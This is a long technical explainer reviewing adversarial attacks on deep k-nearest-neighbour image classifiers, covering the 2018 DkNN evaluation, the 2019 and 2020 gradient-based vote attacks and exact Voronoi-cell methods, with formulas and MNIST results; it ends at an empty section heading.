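Papernot and McDaniel print grids of images from successful attacks, arranged by original class and by DkNN's prediction. They judge every image to be either ambiguous or so altered that it now shows the predicted digit. This fits their argument that an attack must redraw the digit to change its nearest neighbours at the first layer. If they are right, many of these images aren't adversarial examples.

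Papernot and McDaniel make a reasonable point about the size of the allowed change. A limit of 0.3 lets each pixel move by up to 76 steps out of 255, enough to turn a black background dark grey or to fade a stroke noticeably. Tramèr and colleagues make a similar complaint about limits on the number of pixels changed. They cite evidence that altering 25 pixels of an MNIST image is enough to change how people classify it, and they doubt the high accuracy claimed for a defence when 55 pixels may change. Papernot and McDaniel conclude that researchers need a definition of robustness closer to human perception.

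They base the claim of ambiguity on their own inspection of the images. They chose the examples by order of appearance in the test set, which guards against picking convenient ones, but they did not ask people to label the images without knowing the original digit.

The bigger difficulty is that the attack was likely to produce ambiguous digits whatever the defence. On MNIST, the first layer applies 64 filters to overlapping patches of 8 by 8 pixels, so it produces 64 numbers for each patch of 64 pixels. An image with nearly the same first-layer representation as the guide will therefore usually have nearly the same pixels. Step 2 nearly amounts to redrawing x as g as far as the budget permits, and a 4 partly redrawn as a 9 is ambiguous. The grids show the result of imitating one particular image at the first layer. They can't show that every image that fools DkNN must look ambiguous, and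 in Sitawarin and Wagner's later attacks only a few of the altered digits might change which digit a person sees.

### What the attack left untried

DkNN's prediction depends on the pooled vote, which the three later layers can decide on their own. The attack nevertheless targeted only the first layer, where representations are hardest to move. It assumed that later layers would follow the first. Sitawarin and Wagner say this assumption makes intuitive sense but can be excessively strict, because the attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class, whichever examples they are.

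The assumption holds for a perfect match but may not hold for the partial match that a limited perturbation budget allows. The later layers can magnify any difference left at the first layer, as they do with ordinary adversarial examples. Here this can work against the attacker, because the objective does not control the direction in which the difference grows.

The choice of guide may also be a problem. The closest example to x from another class is likely to be untypical of its class, such as a 9 written almost like a 4. Its nearest neighbours at the first layer may include many 4s. The nearest example with a different label is then closer to the guide than the guide's 75th neighbour is. In the earlier triangle-inequality argument, this makes b smaller than a, so no match, however close, is certain to win all 75 votes. A more typical 9 would have fewer neighbours from other classes but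 would be further from x. Papernot and McDaniel tried one guide for each image, though the attacker could have tried guides from all nine other classes and kept the best result.

The method's inventors had also found it unreliable on digit images. Its higher success rate on SVHN, with a third of the MNIST budget, is consistent with this, since SVHN consists of colour photographs, but it could also mean that the MNIST network's representations are harder to move. Carlini and Wagner had already warned in 2017 against evaluating defences only on MNIST, because some of the detectors they studied made attacks slightly harder there but not on CIFAR-10. Papernot and McDaniel did include a harder dataset, and their defence did much worse on it.

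### What counts as an adaptive evaluation

The most useful standards for judging Papernot and McDaniel's 2018 test come from Carlini and Wagner, who examined ten detectors and defeated all of them. They recommend testing a detector against a static attacker, a white-box attacker, and one who knows how the detector was trained but does not have its parameters. The last test is worth running only if the static attacker fails and the white-box attacker succeeds. By these standards, Papernot and McDaniel covered the two cases that mattered, at least in how much they let the attacker know.

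The defence's designers were ahead of much of the field in trying an adaptive attack in 2018. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose designers did so rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The weak point of their test was the objective the informed attacker minimised. Carlini and Wagner had found that the most obvious objective often makes a defence look much more robust than it is.

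One of their cases shows what a better objective involves. The defence was a separate network that labels inputs as natural or adversarial, and it caught 98% of the adversarial MNIST images from an attacker who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner combined classifier and detector into a single function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", whose score is

$$G(x)_{11}=(Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

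Here Z_F holds the classifier's scores and Z_D is the detector's output, which is positive when the detector flags the input. If the classifier's highest score is positive, the eleventh class has the top score exactly when the detector flags the input. An ordinary attack that steers this function towards one of the ten digits must therefore fool both the classifier and the detector. It succeeded every time, with a mean L2 perturbation of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the unprotected network. Its objective covers the whole defence, whereas the objective of the 2018 attack on DkNN includes neither the neighbours' labels nor the vote.

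Athalye and colleagues add that an adaptive attack must come after the designer has completely specified the defence, and that only the stated threat model may restrict it. They ask designers for specific, testable claims, such as 90% accuracy against a white-box attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.031. "Robust to the adaptive attacks we considered" is not a claim of this kind, because nobody could refute it with a new attack. They also list signs that an attack is failing for reasons unrelated to the defence's strength:

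- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones
- attacks without access to the model do better than white-box attacks
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss
- success does not rise with the budget, or does not reach 100% when the budget is unlimited

BIM's advantage over the adaptive attack on DkNN resembles the second item on the list, since in both cases the attacker with less information does better. Papernot and McDaniel report only one budget per dataset for the feature adversaries, so the last check can't be made from their figures. Athalye and colleagues also suggest running several attacks and keeping the most damaging result for each image. If Papernot and McDaniel had combined BIM and the feature adversaries this way, the success rate on MNIST would have been at least as high as BIM's alone.

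Tramèr and colleagues also say that the objective should be consistent, so that a better value always means a stronger attack. They describe many evaluations in which even a perfect optimiser could have failed, because the objective was a poor proxy for success. The first-layer distance is inconsistent whenever the budget is too small for a complete match. Of two images within the budget, the one closer to the guide may have fewer neighbours of the wrong class.

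They do not regard feature adversaries as weak in general. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they attacked a detector that checks whether a network's class scores stay stable when noise is added to the image. Matching the scores of a clean image from another class fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When they averaged the objective over the noise, the detector caught none. Against a classifier built on the features of a separate, pre-trained network, matching those features succeeded on every image. In both cases they matched the quantities the defence uses to make its decision, which came late in the network. DkNN uses every layer, so an equivalent attack would need to include all of them.

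An attack with a sensible objective may still fail. Tramèr and colleagues say that the designers of another of the thirteen defences they studied, a set of adversarially trained detectors, seemed to have done everything right. However, the designers' attack raised the scores of all the wrong-class detectors when only one of them mattered. Targeting one class at a time and keeping the best result lowered the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detector rejecting 5% of clean images. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also recommends designing such attacks by hand for each defence. Sitawarin and Wagner had already done this for DkNN in 2019, building the neighbour vote into the objective and re-running the first-layer attack as a baseline.

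## How can gradients be used against a vote among neighbours?

Sitawarin and Wagner kept the DkNN computation up to the distances between representations, which has a useful gradient, and replaced the final label count with a smooth function that gradient descent can minimise. They first built the attack for a plain kNN classifier on pixels, then extended it to the network layers in DkNN.

### Pulling an image towards several guides

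The attacker picks m training examples near the image x, called guide samples, and a wrong class to move x into. If g₁ to g_m are the guide samples, the simplest objective is a signed sum of squared distances:

$$\hat\delta=\arg\min_{\delta}\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\|g_i-(x+\delta)\|_2^2\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\;\;x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

The weight w_i is 1 if g_i belongs to the chosen wrong class and −1 otherwise, so minimising the sum moves the image towards the wrong class and away from the true one. Here ε is the budget, p is 2 or infinity, and d is the number of pixels.

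This objective has a gradient everywhere, but it fits a vote among neighbours badly. Suppose that all the guides come from the wrong class, and let ḡ be their average. With x′ = x + δ,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|g_i-x'\|_2^2=m\,\|x'-\bar g\|_2^2+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|g_i-\bar g\|_2^2$$

The last term does not depend on x′, so the attacker is only moving the image towards the average of the guides. Adding guides from the true class can make the attack worse. If there are equal numbers of guides from each class, the squared terms in x′ cancel and leave a linear function, whose minimum lies at the edge of the budget regardless of the votes there.

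A kNN vote counts only the k nearest examples, regardless of how near they are. The workshop slides for *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) give an example with five guides, where the image needs to be close to only two. Effort to approach the other three is wasted, but the attacker can't easily tell in advance which two will matter. Squared distance also distributes the effort badly. Each term's gradient is twice as long as the distance, so the farthest guide pulls hardest, although it is the least likely to become a neighbour.

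### Giving the vote a slope

As a function of a guide's distance from x′, its vote is a step, which is flat on both sides of the threshold η and jumps there. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1:

$$\hat\delta=\arg\min_{\delta}\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\sigma\big(\|g_i-(x+\delta)\|_2-\eta\big)\qquad\text{with}\quad\sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha u}}$$

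The sigmoid is near 0 for a guide well inside the threshold, ½ for one on it, and near 1 for one far outside. When every weight is 1, the sum approximates the number of guides that have no vote. As the constant α grows, the sigmoid becomes steeper and approaches the original step.

Recall the image whose fifth neighbour lies at distance 3.0, with a training example of the attacker's class at 3.2. When a small change brings that example to 3.1, the vote count stays the same, but with α = 4 its sigmoid value falls from 0.69 to 0.60. Gradient descent can follow that fall. The gradient with respect to the image is

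$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\;\alpha\,\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)\;\frac{x'-g_i}{\|x'-g_i\|_2}$$

where σ_i is the sigmoid value of guide i. The fraction is a vector of length 1, so it gives only a direction. The factor ασ_i(1 − σ_i) sets the strength of the pull. It peaks at α/4 when the guide lies exactly on the threshold, and falls off on both sides.

Take a threshold of 1 and three guides of the wrong class, at distances 0.8, 1.5 and 3.0. Only the first has a vote.

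| Distance | Sigmoid value (steepness 4) | Pull, squared distance | Pull, steepness 4 | Pull, steepness 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.86 | 0.013 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 3.0 | 0.42 | 0.00000008 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 0.001 | practically 0 |

The sigmoid values add up to 2.19, close to the true number of guides without a vote, which is two. With squared distances, the guide at 3.0 pulls almost four times as hard as the guide at 0.8. With the sigmoid at steepness 4, the near guide pulls about 640 times as hard as the far one, so distant guides hardly affect the result. The scheme still wastes some effort, because the strongest pull comes from the guide at 0.8, which already has its vote.

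The last column shows why the attacker doesn't choose a very steep curve. At steepness 40 the sigmoid copies the step much better than a gentle curve, which misjudges the votes, but all three pulls nearly vanish, so the optimiser again has almost nothing to follow.

Sitawarin and Wagner fixed the steepness at 4 and say that they made little effort to tune such settings. The effect of the steepness depends on the scale of the distances. Because DkNN uses cosine similarity, they scale each representation to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. On that scale, a steepness of 4 is very gentle. The sigmoid needs a distance of 1.1, more than half the possible range, to climb from 0.1 to 0.9. A guide 0.1 inside the threshold scores 0.40, and one 0.1 outside scores 0.60. The objective therefore only roughly approximates the vote, but nearly every guide still affects the gradient. In 2020,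 Sitawarin and Wagner explained that they had chosen a sigmoid with cosine distance in mind, because cosine distance is bounded. With ordinary Euclidean distances, the exponential in the sigmoid can overflow or underflow.

### Adding up the layers

For DkNN, the attacker measures the distances between representations and sums the soft votes over all l layers:

$$\hat\delta=\arg\min_{\delta}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}w_i\,\sigma\big(\|f_\lambda(g_i)-f_\lambda(x+\delta)\|_2-\eta_\lambda\big)$$

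under the same constraints. Each layer has its own threshold η_λ, because a typical distance at one layer may be large or small at another. Since the sigmoid keeps each guide's contribution between 0 and 1 at every layer, no layer can dominate the sum through the size of its distances alone.

With 75 guides and four layers, the sum runs from 0 to 300, like the nonconformity it approximates. The two can differ because nonconformity counts the labels of the actual neighbours, while the soft sum covers only the guides. If the attacker wants the input classified as a 9, a 9 outside the guide set that becomes a neighbour helps the attack without improving the objective.

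The gradient now has to travel back through the network. Let J_λ hold the derivative of each number in layer λ's representation with respect to each pixel. If v_λ is the combined pull of the guides at that layer, the pixel gradient is

$$\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}J_\lambda^{\top}v_\lambda$$

and one backward pass computes the whole sum. Where a tiny pixel change moves the representation a long way, as it often does at late layers, the entries of J_λ are large and the same pull produces a larger pixel gradient. The optimisation therefore tends to win votes at the layers where they are cheapest. The attacker does not have to decide which layers to concentrate on, whereas the 2018 attack committed itself to the first.

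### Which guides and which threshold?

The objective allows guides from several classes, but Sitawarin and Wagner found that taking all of them from one wrong class works reasonably well. They average the training examples of each class, pick the wrong class whose average is closest to x, and use the m examples of that class nearest to x as guides. On DkNN, they set m equal to k, which is 75, and measure nearness by the first-layer representation, a choice they call arbitrary. The same 75 examples serve as guides at every layer.

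As a result, every weight in their experiments is 1, and nothing in the objective pushes the image away from examples of its true class. Those examples drop out of the vote only if wrong-class examples come closer to the image. Using more guides makes success more likely but requires more computation and may require a larger perturbation. Although any wrong label counts as success, in practice the attack steers each image towards only one class.

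The threshold should ideally change as the image moves, but updating it requires a new neighbour search each time. Sitawarin and Wagner used a fixed η, the average distance from each training example to its k-th nearest neighbour. (Their 2020 description of the attack instead sets η to the distance from x to its k-th neighbour at the start.) If the fixed value is too small, the attack brings the guides closer than it needs to, which changes the image more than necessary. A value that is too large is more harmful. Suppose that k = 5 and that the attack has brought five guides inside η while six examples of the true class are still nearer. The objective counts all five guides as voters, but the five nearest neighbours are all from the true class, so the prediction has not changed. Tramèr and colleagues warn about this kind of inconsistent objective, and Sitawarin and Wagner later addressed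 it by recomputing the threshold and the guides during the attack.

### Staying within the budget

The optimiser also has to respect the limit on the perturbation and keep pixel values between 0 and 1. For L-infinity attacks, Sitawarin and Wagner used a change of variable due to Carlini and Wagner. Each pixel j has a lower bound b_l and an upper bound b_u, and the attack writes the pixel as

$$x'_j=b_l+\tfrac12\big(\tanh(v_j)+1\big)(b_u-b_l)$$

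The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so v_j can take any value without the pixel leaving its range. For example, a pixel of 0.1 with a budget of 0.2 has bounds of 0 and 0.3. Then v_j = 0 gives 0.15, v_j = 1 gives 0.26, and no value of v_j gives more than 0.3. Because the optimiser works on v, its steps never have to be corrected to keep pixels within their bounds.

An L2 limit is harder to build in this way, because it ties all the pixels together. Here the change of variable only keeps pixels between 0 and 1, and a penalty is added to the objective:

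$$c\cdot\max\{0,\;\|\delta\|_2^2-\varepsilon^2\}$$

For the standard L2 attack, Sitawarin and Wagner set ε to 0, so that any change was penalized, and began with c = 1. They searched for a better c in five steps, raising it after a success to find a smaller perturbation and lowering it after a failure. This attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so its success rate alone means little. The L2 size of the perturbation measures how much change the attack needed.

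They minimised the objective with 400 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that scales each variable's step by the recent size of its gradients. This scaling means that the faint gradients from the flat parts of the sigmoid can still produce useful steps. To save time, they checked the prediction only at steps 320, 360 and 400. An image that first fooled the classifier at step 50 therefore could not be recorded before step 320, and the final perturbation may be larger than the smallest successful one the optimiser passed through.

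### Results on plain kNN

Sitawarin and Wagner tested only on MNIST because, they argued, earlier research had found other tasks even easier to attack. They trained the network on the 60,000 training images and used the same images as the pool of neighbours. They set aside 750 test images, 75 per digit, for calibration and measured accuracy on the remaining 9,250. The plain kNN classifier used exact neighbour search, while DkNN used approximate hashing, as in its original design. According to the slides, the plain classifier also used cosine distance and k = 75.

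They compared their attack on kNN with two simpler ones that do not use gradients. The mean attack finds the wrong class whose average image is closest to x and moves x straight towards that average until the label changes. It needs no knowledge of the classifier except the labels it outputs. The naive attack starts from the nearest training example of any other class and adds examples of that class until it has half of k (38 here). It then moves x towards their average.

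| Attack on plain kNN | Accuracy left | Mean L2 size of successful changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.74% | |
| Mean attack | 5.89% | 8.611 |
| Naive attack | 78.34% | 8.599 |
| Gradient attack, L2 penalty | 9.89% | 6.565 |
| Gradient attack, L-infinity 0.2 | 85.14% | 5.282 |

The gradient attack with the L2 penalty fools the classifier almost as often as the mean attack, and its changes are about a quarter smaller. But 6.565 is still a large change for an MNIST digit, and the slides describe most of the altered images as visibly changed.

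Sitawarin and Wagner were surprised that the naive attack did so poorly, and concluded that the choice of target examples matters a great deal. The naive attack starts from the nearest example of another class, which is also how the 2018 attack on DkNN chose its guide, so it too may aim at atypical examples. The mean attack avoids this problem by aiming at the centre of a class, but it has to move the input further.

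An attack that only moves straight towards wrong-class examples can miss the smallest successful change. Sitawarin and Wagner describe a version of the naive attack for k = 1 that moves x towards each wrong-class example in turn and keeps the shortest successful change. They call it optimal, but a two-dimensional example contradicts this. Suppose the only true-class example is at (0, 0), the only wrong-class example is at (4, 0) and the image is at (0, 3). The label changes once the first coordinate passes 2. Moving straight towards the wrong-class example takes a distance of 2.5, but moving parallel to the first axis takes only 2. A gradient attack with an L2 penalty can find this shorter route.

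Most of the apparent resistance in the L-infinity result is due to the budget. Changing each pixel by at most 0.2 produces a total change with an L2 size of at most 5.6, while the L2 attack needed 6.565 on average, so many of the adversarial images it found cannot fit within the L-infinity budget. The changes in the successful L-infinity images have a mean L2 size of 5.282, about the same as changing 700 of the 784 pixels by the full 0.2. Sitawarin and Wagner also suspect that 0.2 was too small, and that an L-infinity limit is a poor fit for a classifier based on Euclidean distance.

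### Results on DkNN

They also re-ran Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack on DkNN. This attack matches the first-layer representation of one guide image. They used the same optimiser for the L-infinity version and added an L2 version with the penalty described above.

| Attack on DkNN | Limit on the change | Accuracy left | Mean L2 size of successful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.83% | |
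| Mean attack | none | 13.13% | 4.408 |
| 2018 attack | L-infinity 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.660 |
| 2018 attack | none, L2 penalty | 16.02% | 3.459 |
| 2018 attack | L2 about 3.48 | 50.04% | 3.435 |
| Gradient attack | L-infinity 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.476 |
| Gradient attack | none, L2 penalty | 0.00% | 2.164 |
| Gradient attack | L2 about 3.48 | 0.59% | 3.375 |

With the same L-infinity budget of 0.2, DkNN correctly classifies about 8,220 of the 9,250 test images under the 2018 attack and about 1,610 under the gradient attack. The mean perturbation is smaller for the 2018 attack (2.660 against 3.476), but that doesn't make it more efficient, because the means cover only successful attacks and the few images that the 2018 attack could change were probably the easiest.

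The L2 rows avoid this problem because the gradient attack succeeded on every image, including the hard ones, and still needed smaller changes on average. If the size of the changes is not limited, an attack that works properly should eventually fool the classifier on every image. The 2018 attack fails on about one image in six, which points to a fault in the attack, since the defence is equally strong in every row. The mean attack, which uses neither the network's parameters nor any gradient, also leaves a lower accuracy than the 2018 attack, though with larger changes.

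To compare the two attacks with changes of similar size, Sitawarin and Wagner set ε to 3.476, the mean size of the changes in the gradient attack's L-infinity images, and made c just large enough that the optimisation still succeeded with little violation of the limit. The 2018 attack then fooled DkNN on about half of the images, and the gradient attack on nearly all of them. The gradient attack made larger changes than in the version with no maximum, because changes below ε were not penalised and the optimiser used them to win more votes, which also raised the credibility. At about the same L2 size, the L-infinity version left DkNN with 17.44% accuracy and the L2 version with 0.59%. An L-infinity limit forces the attacker to spread the change thinly over many pixels, while an L2 limit allows large changes to a few strokes.

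Accuracy under the gradient attack falls as the L-infinity budget grows, reaching zero at 0.3. In the re-run, accuracy fell much more slowly under the 2018 attack. The re-run does not seem to have weakened the older attack, which caused errors on about 11% of images at 0.2. That is plausible given the original 19.6% at 0.3.

The new attack looks like a smaller advance when compared with BIM, the iterative attack on the plain network. In the tests by Papernot and McDaniel, BIM had already reduced DkNN's accuracy to 16.8% at a budget of 0.25, against 17.44% for the new attack at 0.2. Sitawarin and Wagner did not run BIM or any other attack on the plain network, so their figures don't show how much of the drop comes from including the votes in the objective. The two teams also trained their systems separately. The experiments do show that DkNN's predictions are not robust at these budgets.

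The same attack needed changes with an average L2 size of 6.565 on plain kNN and only 2.164 on DkNN. The network may make the vote easier to change by magnifying small changes before the search for neighbours. But the attack may also work worse on pixels, where a later version found much smaller changes.

In *ASK*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the attack as a heuristic designed for cosine similarity, and found that it did not work particularly well on CIFAR-10 photographs when the network had been adversarially trained. They proposed a different smooth objective, which compares the image's average similarity to its nearest examples in the true class with its similarity to those in the other classes.

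### The neighbours of an attacked digit

Sitawarin and Wagner show the five nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen image of a 6 at each of the four layers, before and after each attack. All 20 neighbours of the original image are 6s. The attacks target class 5, and all of them change the prediction to 5 except the L-infinity version of the 2018 attack. At the first layer, most neighbours of the attacked images are still 6s. At later layers most are 5s, and at the last layer almost all are.

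The picture shows a single digit and only five of its 75 neighbours at each layer, but it fits an optimisation that changes votes at the later layers, where they are easiest to change. Papernot and McDaniel had seen something similar with attacks on the plain network. They counted the different labels among the 75 neighbours at each layer and found that the number falls from the first layer to the last for both clean and attacked images, but that attacked images have more labels at the early layers.

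Papernot and McDaniel argue that matching the first layer forces an attacker to redraw the digit, but the gradient attack changes the prediction without that match. Whether it redraws the digit anyway depends on the norm used to limit the change. The L-infinity images usually have a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, and the digit looks the same to a person. The L2 attacks often change the strokes meaningfully. One turned a 6 into a 5 for DkNN by fading part of the line that closes the loop, and a person might also hesitate over the result. In other examples, some 4s have a closed top and could pass for 9s, and one 3 looks close to an 8. As in the 2018 test, these are the researchers' own impressions. They take the visible changes as a sign that L2 size is not always a good measure of how noticeable a change is, and as some hope for the defence.

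## How was the attack on the neighbour vote made stronger?

The 2019 attack fooled DkNN on every MNIST image when nothing limited the size of the change, but its changes were not necessarily as small as possible. An attack that changes images more than it needs to makes a defence look stronger than it is. For plain kNN with k = 1, *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) gives a method that finds the smallest successful change exactly, so researchers can measure the excess. In a test on handwritten 3s and 5s, the 2019 attack's changes were 39% larger on average than the smallest ones.

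Sitawarin and Wagner published a stronger attack in 2020. It still uses gradient descent to pull an image towards guide samples, but it replaces the sigmoid and fixes several faults in the surrounding procedure. The attack searches for the smallest L2 change that produces any wrong label. They did not attempt L-infinity attacks, because gradient methods generally work badly for finding the smallest L-infinity change.

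### A loss that stops at the threshold

The new objective is

$$\hat\delta=\arg\min_{\delta}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\Big\{w_i\big(\|g_i-(x+\delta)\|_2^2-\eta^2\big)+\Delta,\;0\Big\}+c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The guides g_i, the weights w_i and the threshold η have the same meaning as before, and the last term penalises large changes. A function of the form max{…, 0} is called a hinge. For a wrong-class guide, the hinge is zero inside the threshold and grows with the squared distance outside it. For a true-class guide, the hinge is zero outside the threshold and grows as the guide gets nearer. The constant Δ, for example 0.00001, leaves a tiny gap so that guides from the two classes don't tie at the same distance.

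Suppose k = 5, the image shows a 3, and its fifth neighbour lies at distance 4.0, so η² is 16. The attack uses three images of a 5 and three images of a 3 as guides.

| Guide | Distance | Contribution to the loss | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.64 | pulls |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.25 | pulls |
| 3 | 3.0 | 7.00 | pushes away |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | pushes away |
| 3 | 3.8 | 1.56 | pushes away |

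Under the hinge, the 5 at distance 3.9 has no further effect because it already has a vote. Under the sigmoid, a guide just inside the threshold pulled almost as hard as any guide could, so the attack wasted effort on a vote it had already won. The hinge also has no exponential that could overflow.

However, it brings back one weakness of plain squared distances, because the farthest of the 5s still outside the threshold influences the attack most. This matters little when the attack uses few guides, since it then needs all of them.

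For DkNN, the attack again sums the terms over the layers. Unlike the sigmoid, the hinge has no upper limit, so a layer with large distances could dominate the sum. Scaling each representation to length 1, as cosine distance allows, prevents this by limiting squared distances to at most 4.

### Guides from both classes, recomputed on the way

The 2019 attack fixed the threshold and the guides before the first step, so both became less accurate as the image changed. The new attack recomputes them every p steps. A smaller p keeps them more accurate but slows the attack, and Sitawarin and Wagner recommend between about 10 and 100. They used 20 in their tests on plain kNN.

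They also found it better to take half the guides from the true class, whereas the 2019 attack used only wrong-class guides. The earlier two-dimensional example shows the benefit. The true-class example is at (0, 0), the wrong-class example is at (4, 0) and the image is at (0, 3), so the shortest route to a wrong label runs parallel to the first axis. At the starting point, the pull towards the wrong-class guide is (8, −6) and the push away from the true-class guide is (0, 6). Their sum, (8, 0), points along that route.

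After the first small step, however, the image is farther from the true-class example than the old threshold of 3, and the push stops. The push resumes when the attack recomputes the threshold, so the two repairs depend on each other.

With plain squared distances and equal numbers of guides from the two classes, the quadratic terms cancelled, leaving a linear function that pushed the image to the edge of the budget. The hinge avoids this because each term stops contributing once its guide is on the right side of the threshold.

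The objective is still stricter than the attacker needs. An image with three 5s and two 3s among its five neighbours is already classified as a 5, but the two 3s inside the threshold still add to the loss, so the optimisation keeps changing the image. Using more guides can also make the change larger than necessary, because each extra wrong-class guide that the attack pulls inside the threshold may require a larger change. The smallest sensible number of guides, m, is k, or k + 1 if k is odd. Sitawarin and Wagner note that the attack is sure to succeed if all the hinge terms reach zero with that many guides. When the attack has to work through a neural network, the optimisation sometimes gets stuck at this number, and adding guides can help. The attack can therefore start with more guides and slowly reduce their number while it keeps succeeding.

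### Several starts and a record of the best image

A neural network between the pixels and the distances makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent can stop at a local minimum where the image is still classified correctly. Adding random noise at the start did not fully solve this. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore also start from the q training images nearest to the original that the classifier assigns to another class. Each of these starts is a successful but very large change to the original, which the attack then tries to shrink.

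1. Start from the original image with a little random noise added.
2. Choose the guides and compute the threshold, and do so again every p steps.
3. Take a gradient step on the loss. The optimiser is RMSprop, which worked slightly better than the Adam method of 2019.
4. At regular intervals, classify the current image. If the label is wrong and the change is the smallest so far, save the image.
5. Repeat the descent with different values of c, chosen by binary search, to balance the size of the change against success.
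6. Repeat everything from each of the q nearby wrong-class images, and return the smallest change saved.

Step 4 fixes the late checks in the 2019 attack. It also makes up for the hinge loss being stricter than necessary, because it saves the image whose neighbours are three 5s and two 3s before the loss pushes it further.

A stronger version would run the attack once for each wrong class and keep the smallest perturbation. With ten digit classes, that takes nine times as long. Sitawarin and Wagner publish results only for the complete attack, so their figures don't show how much each change contributes.

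### How close does it come to the smallest change?

Sitawarin and Wagner tested the attack on plain kNN with Euclidean distance between pixels. They used 200 test images and 1,000 full-size training images of each of the digits 3 and 5. The attack used k + 1 guides and three extra starts. The times are totals for 100 images.

| k | Attack | Mean L2 size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact | 2.4753 | 30 hours |
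| 1 | Approximate Voronoi-cell | 2.4753 | 2 hours |
| 1 | 2019 gradient attack | 3.4337 | 1 minute |
| 1 | 2020 gradient attack | 2.7475 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Approximate Voronoi-cell | 2.9857 | 11 hours |
| 3 | 2019 gradient attack | 3.9132 | 1 minute |
| 3 | 2020 gradient attack | 2.9671 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Approximate Voronoi-cell | 3.2473 | 44 hours |
| 5 | 2019 gradient attack | 3.9757 | 1 minute |
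| 5 | 2020 gradient attack | 3.0913 | 5 minutes |

At k = 1, the new attack's changes are 11% larger than the true minimum, so it still misses some smaller changes. At k = 3, the two best methods are nearly tied. At k = 5, the new attack's changes are 5% smaller than those of the Voronoi-cell method, and the attack runs about 500 times as fast. Nobody knows the true minimum for k = 3 or k = 5 on these data, so the new attack's changes may be 11% or more above it there too.

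Part of the lead at k = 5 comes from the rival doing worse. The test is also easy, with two digits and 2,000 training images, while DkNN on MNIST uses ten digits, 60,000 images and k = 75.

### Why exact search breaks down

The exact attack by Yang and colleagues uses the geometry of kNN. With k = 1, each training example has a region of points that are closer to it than to any other example, called its Voronoi cell. The walls of a cell are flat, each lying halfway between two examples, so linear inequalities describe the cell. Finding the point of a cell nearest to the image is then a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle reliably. The attack solves this problem for every cell with a wrong label and returns the nearest point overall. The result is also a certificate that no smaller change can succeed.

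For larger k, a cell is the set of points that share the same k nearest examples, so there can be as many cells as there are sets of k examples:

$$\binom{n}{k}\ \text{cells, each with up to}\ k(n-k)\ \text{walls}$$

With 2,000 training images, there are at most 2,000 cells at k = 1, about 1.3 billion at k = 3 and about 265 trillion at k = 5. The actual numbers may be lower because many sets of examples have no cell. The exact attack took 30 hours at k = 1, or about a second for each of the 1,000 wrong-class cells per image. At that speed, 265 trillion cells would take millions of years. Each problem also takes longer to solve as k grows, because the number of possible walls rises from 1,999 at k = 1 to 9,975 at k = 5.

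The approximate version avoids most of the computation by searching only the cells that contain the 50 nearest training examples with a different label. At k = 1 it found changes as small as those the exact method found. At larger k, the 50 cells are a very small share of the total, so the search is more likely to miss the nearest wrong-label cell.

Neither version works on DkNN. A cell's walls are flat in representation space, but the attacker changes pixels, and the non-linear layers in between make the walls curved in pixel space. Linear inequalities can't describe the set of images whose representations fall inside a cell, so the quadratic program does not apply. Gradients are still easy to compute through these layers.

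If a network's only non-linearity is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, one could in principle split the pixel space further into pieces on which the network is linear. According to *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method of this kind had been tested only on networks with up to 70 ReLUs. In the DkNN network for MNIST, the first layer alone has 12,544 outputs.

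GeoAdEx, an algorithm by Sitawarin and colleagues, uses the geometry of plain kNN more efficiently. Two neighbouring cells differ in exactly one of their k examples. GeoAdEx starts in the cell that contains the image and lists its walls with their distances from the image. It crosses the nearest wall, adds the new cell's walls to the list, and repeats with the nearest wall left. When that wall leads to a cell with a wrong label, no closer cell with a wrong label can exist, and the search ends. If time runs out first, no attack can succeed at a distance smaller than that of the last wall crossed, a guarantee that a gradient attack can't provide. To handle larger k, GeoAdEx considers only walls between examples that lie close together, and loses both guarantees.

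They compared this faster version with three other attacks on seven datasets, mostly tables of measurements rather than images. GeoAdEx found the smallest mean change on all seven for k = 3 and k = 5. Its average lead over the best other attack was 11% for k = 3, 8% for k = 5 and 4% for k = 7. For k = 7 it found the smallest mean change on only four datasets, and the 2020 gradient attack was slightly better on the other three. This is odd, because GeoAdEx uses that attack's result as its starting limit and should never end up worse. The runs that supplied the limit may have used different settings.

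GeoAdEx was strongest where the classes overlap, because small cells with the wrong label lie close to the image there and other attacks miss them. In some cases it took ten times as long as the next best attack. It was tested only up to k = 7, about a tenth of DkNN's k = 75. Later exact work also covers simpler rules. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022), for instance, computes the smallest adversarial changes for classifiers that use only the nearest prototype.

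### Training a network to imitate the vote

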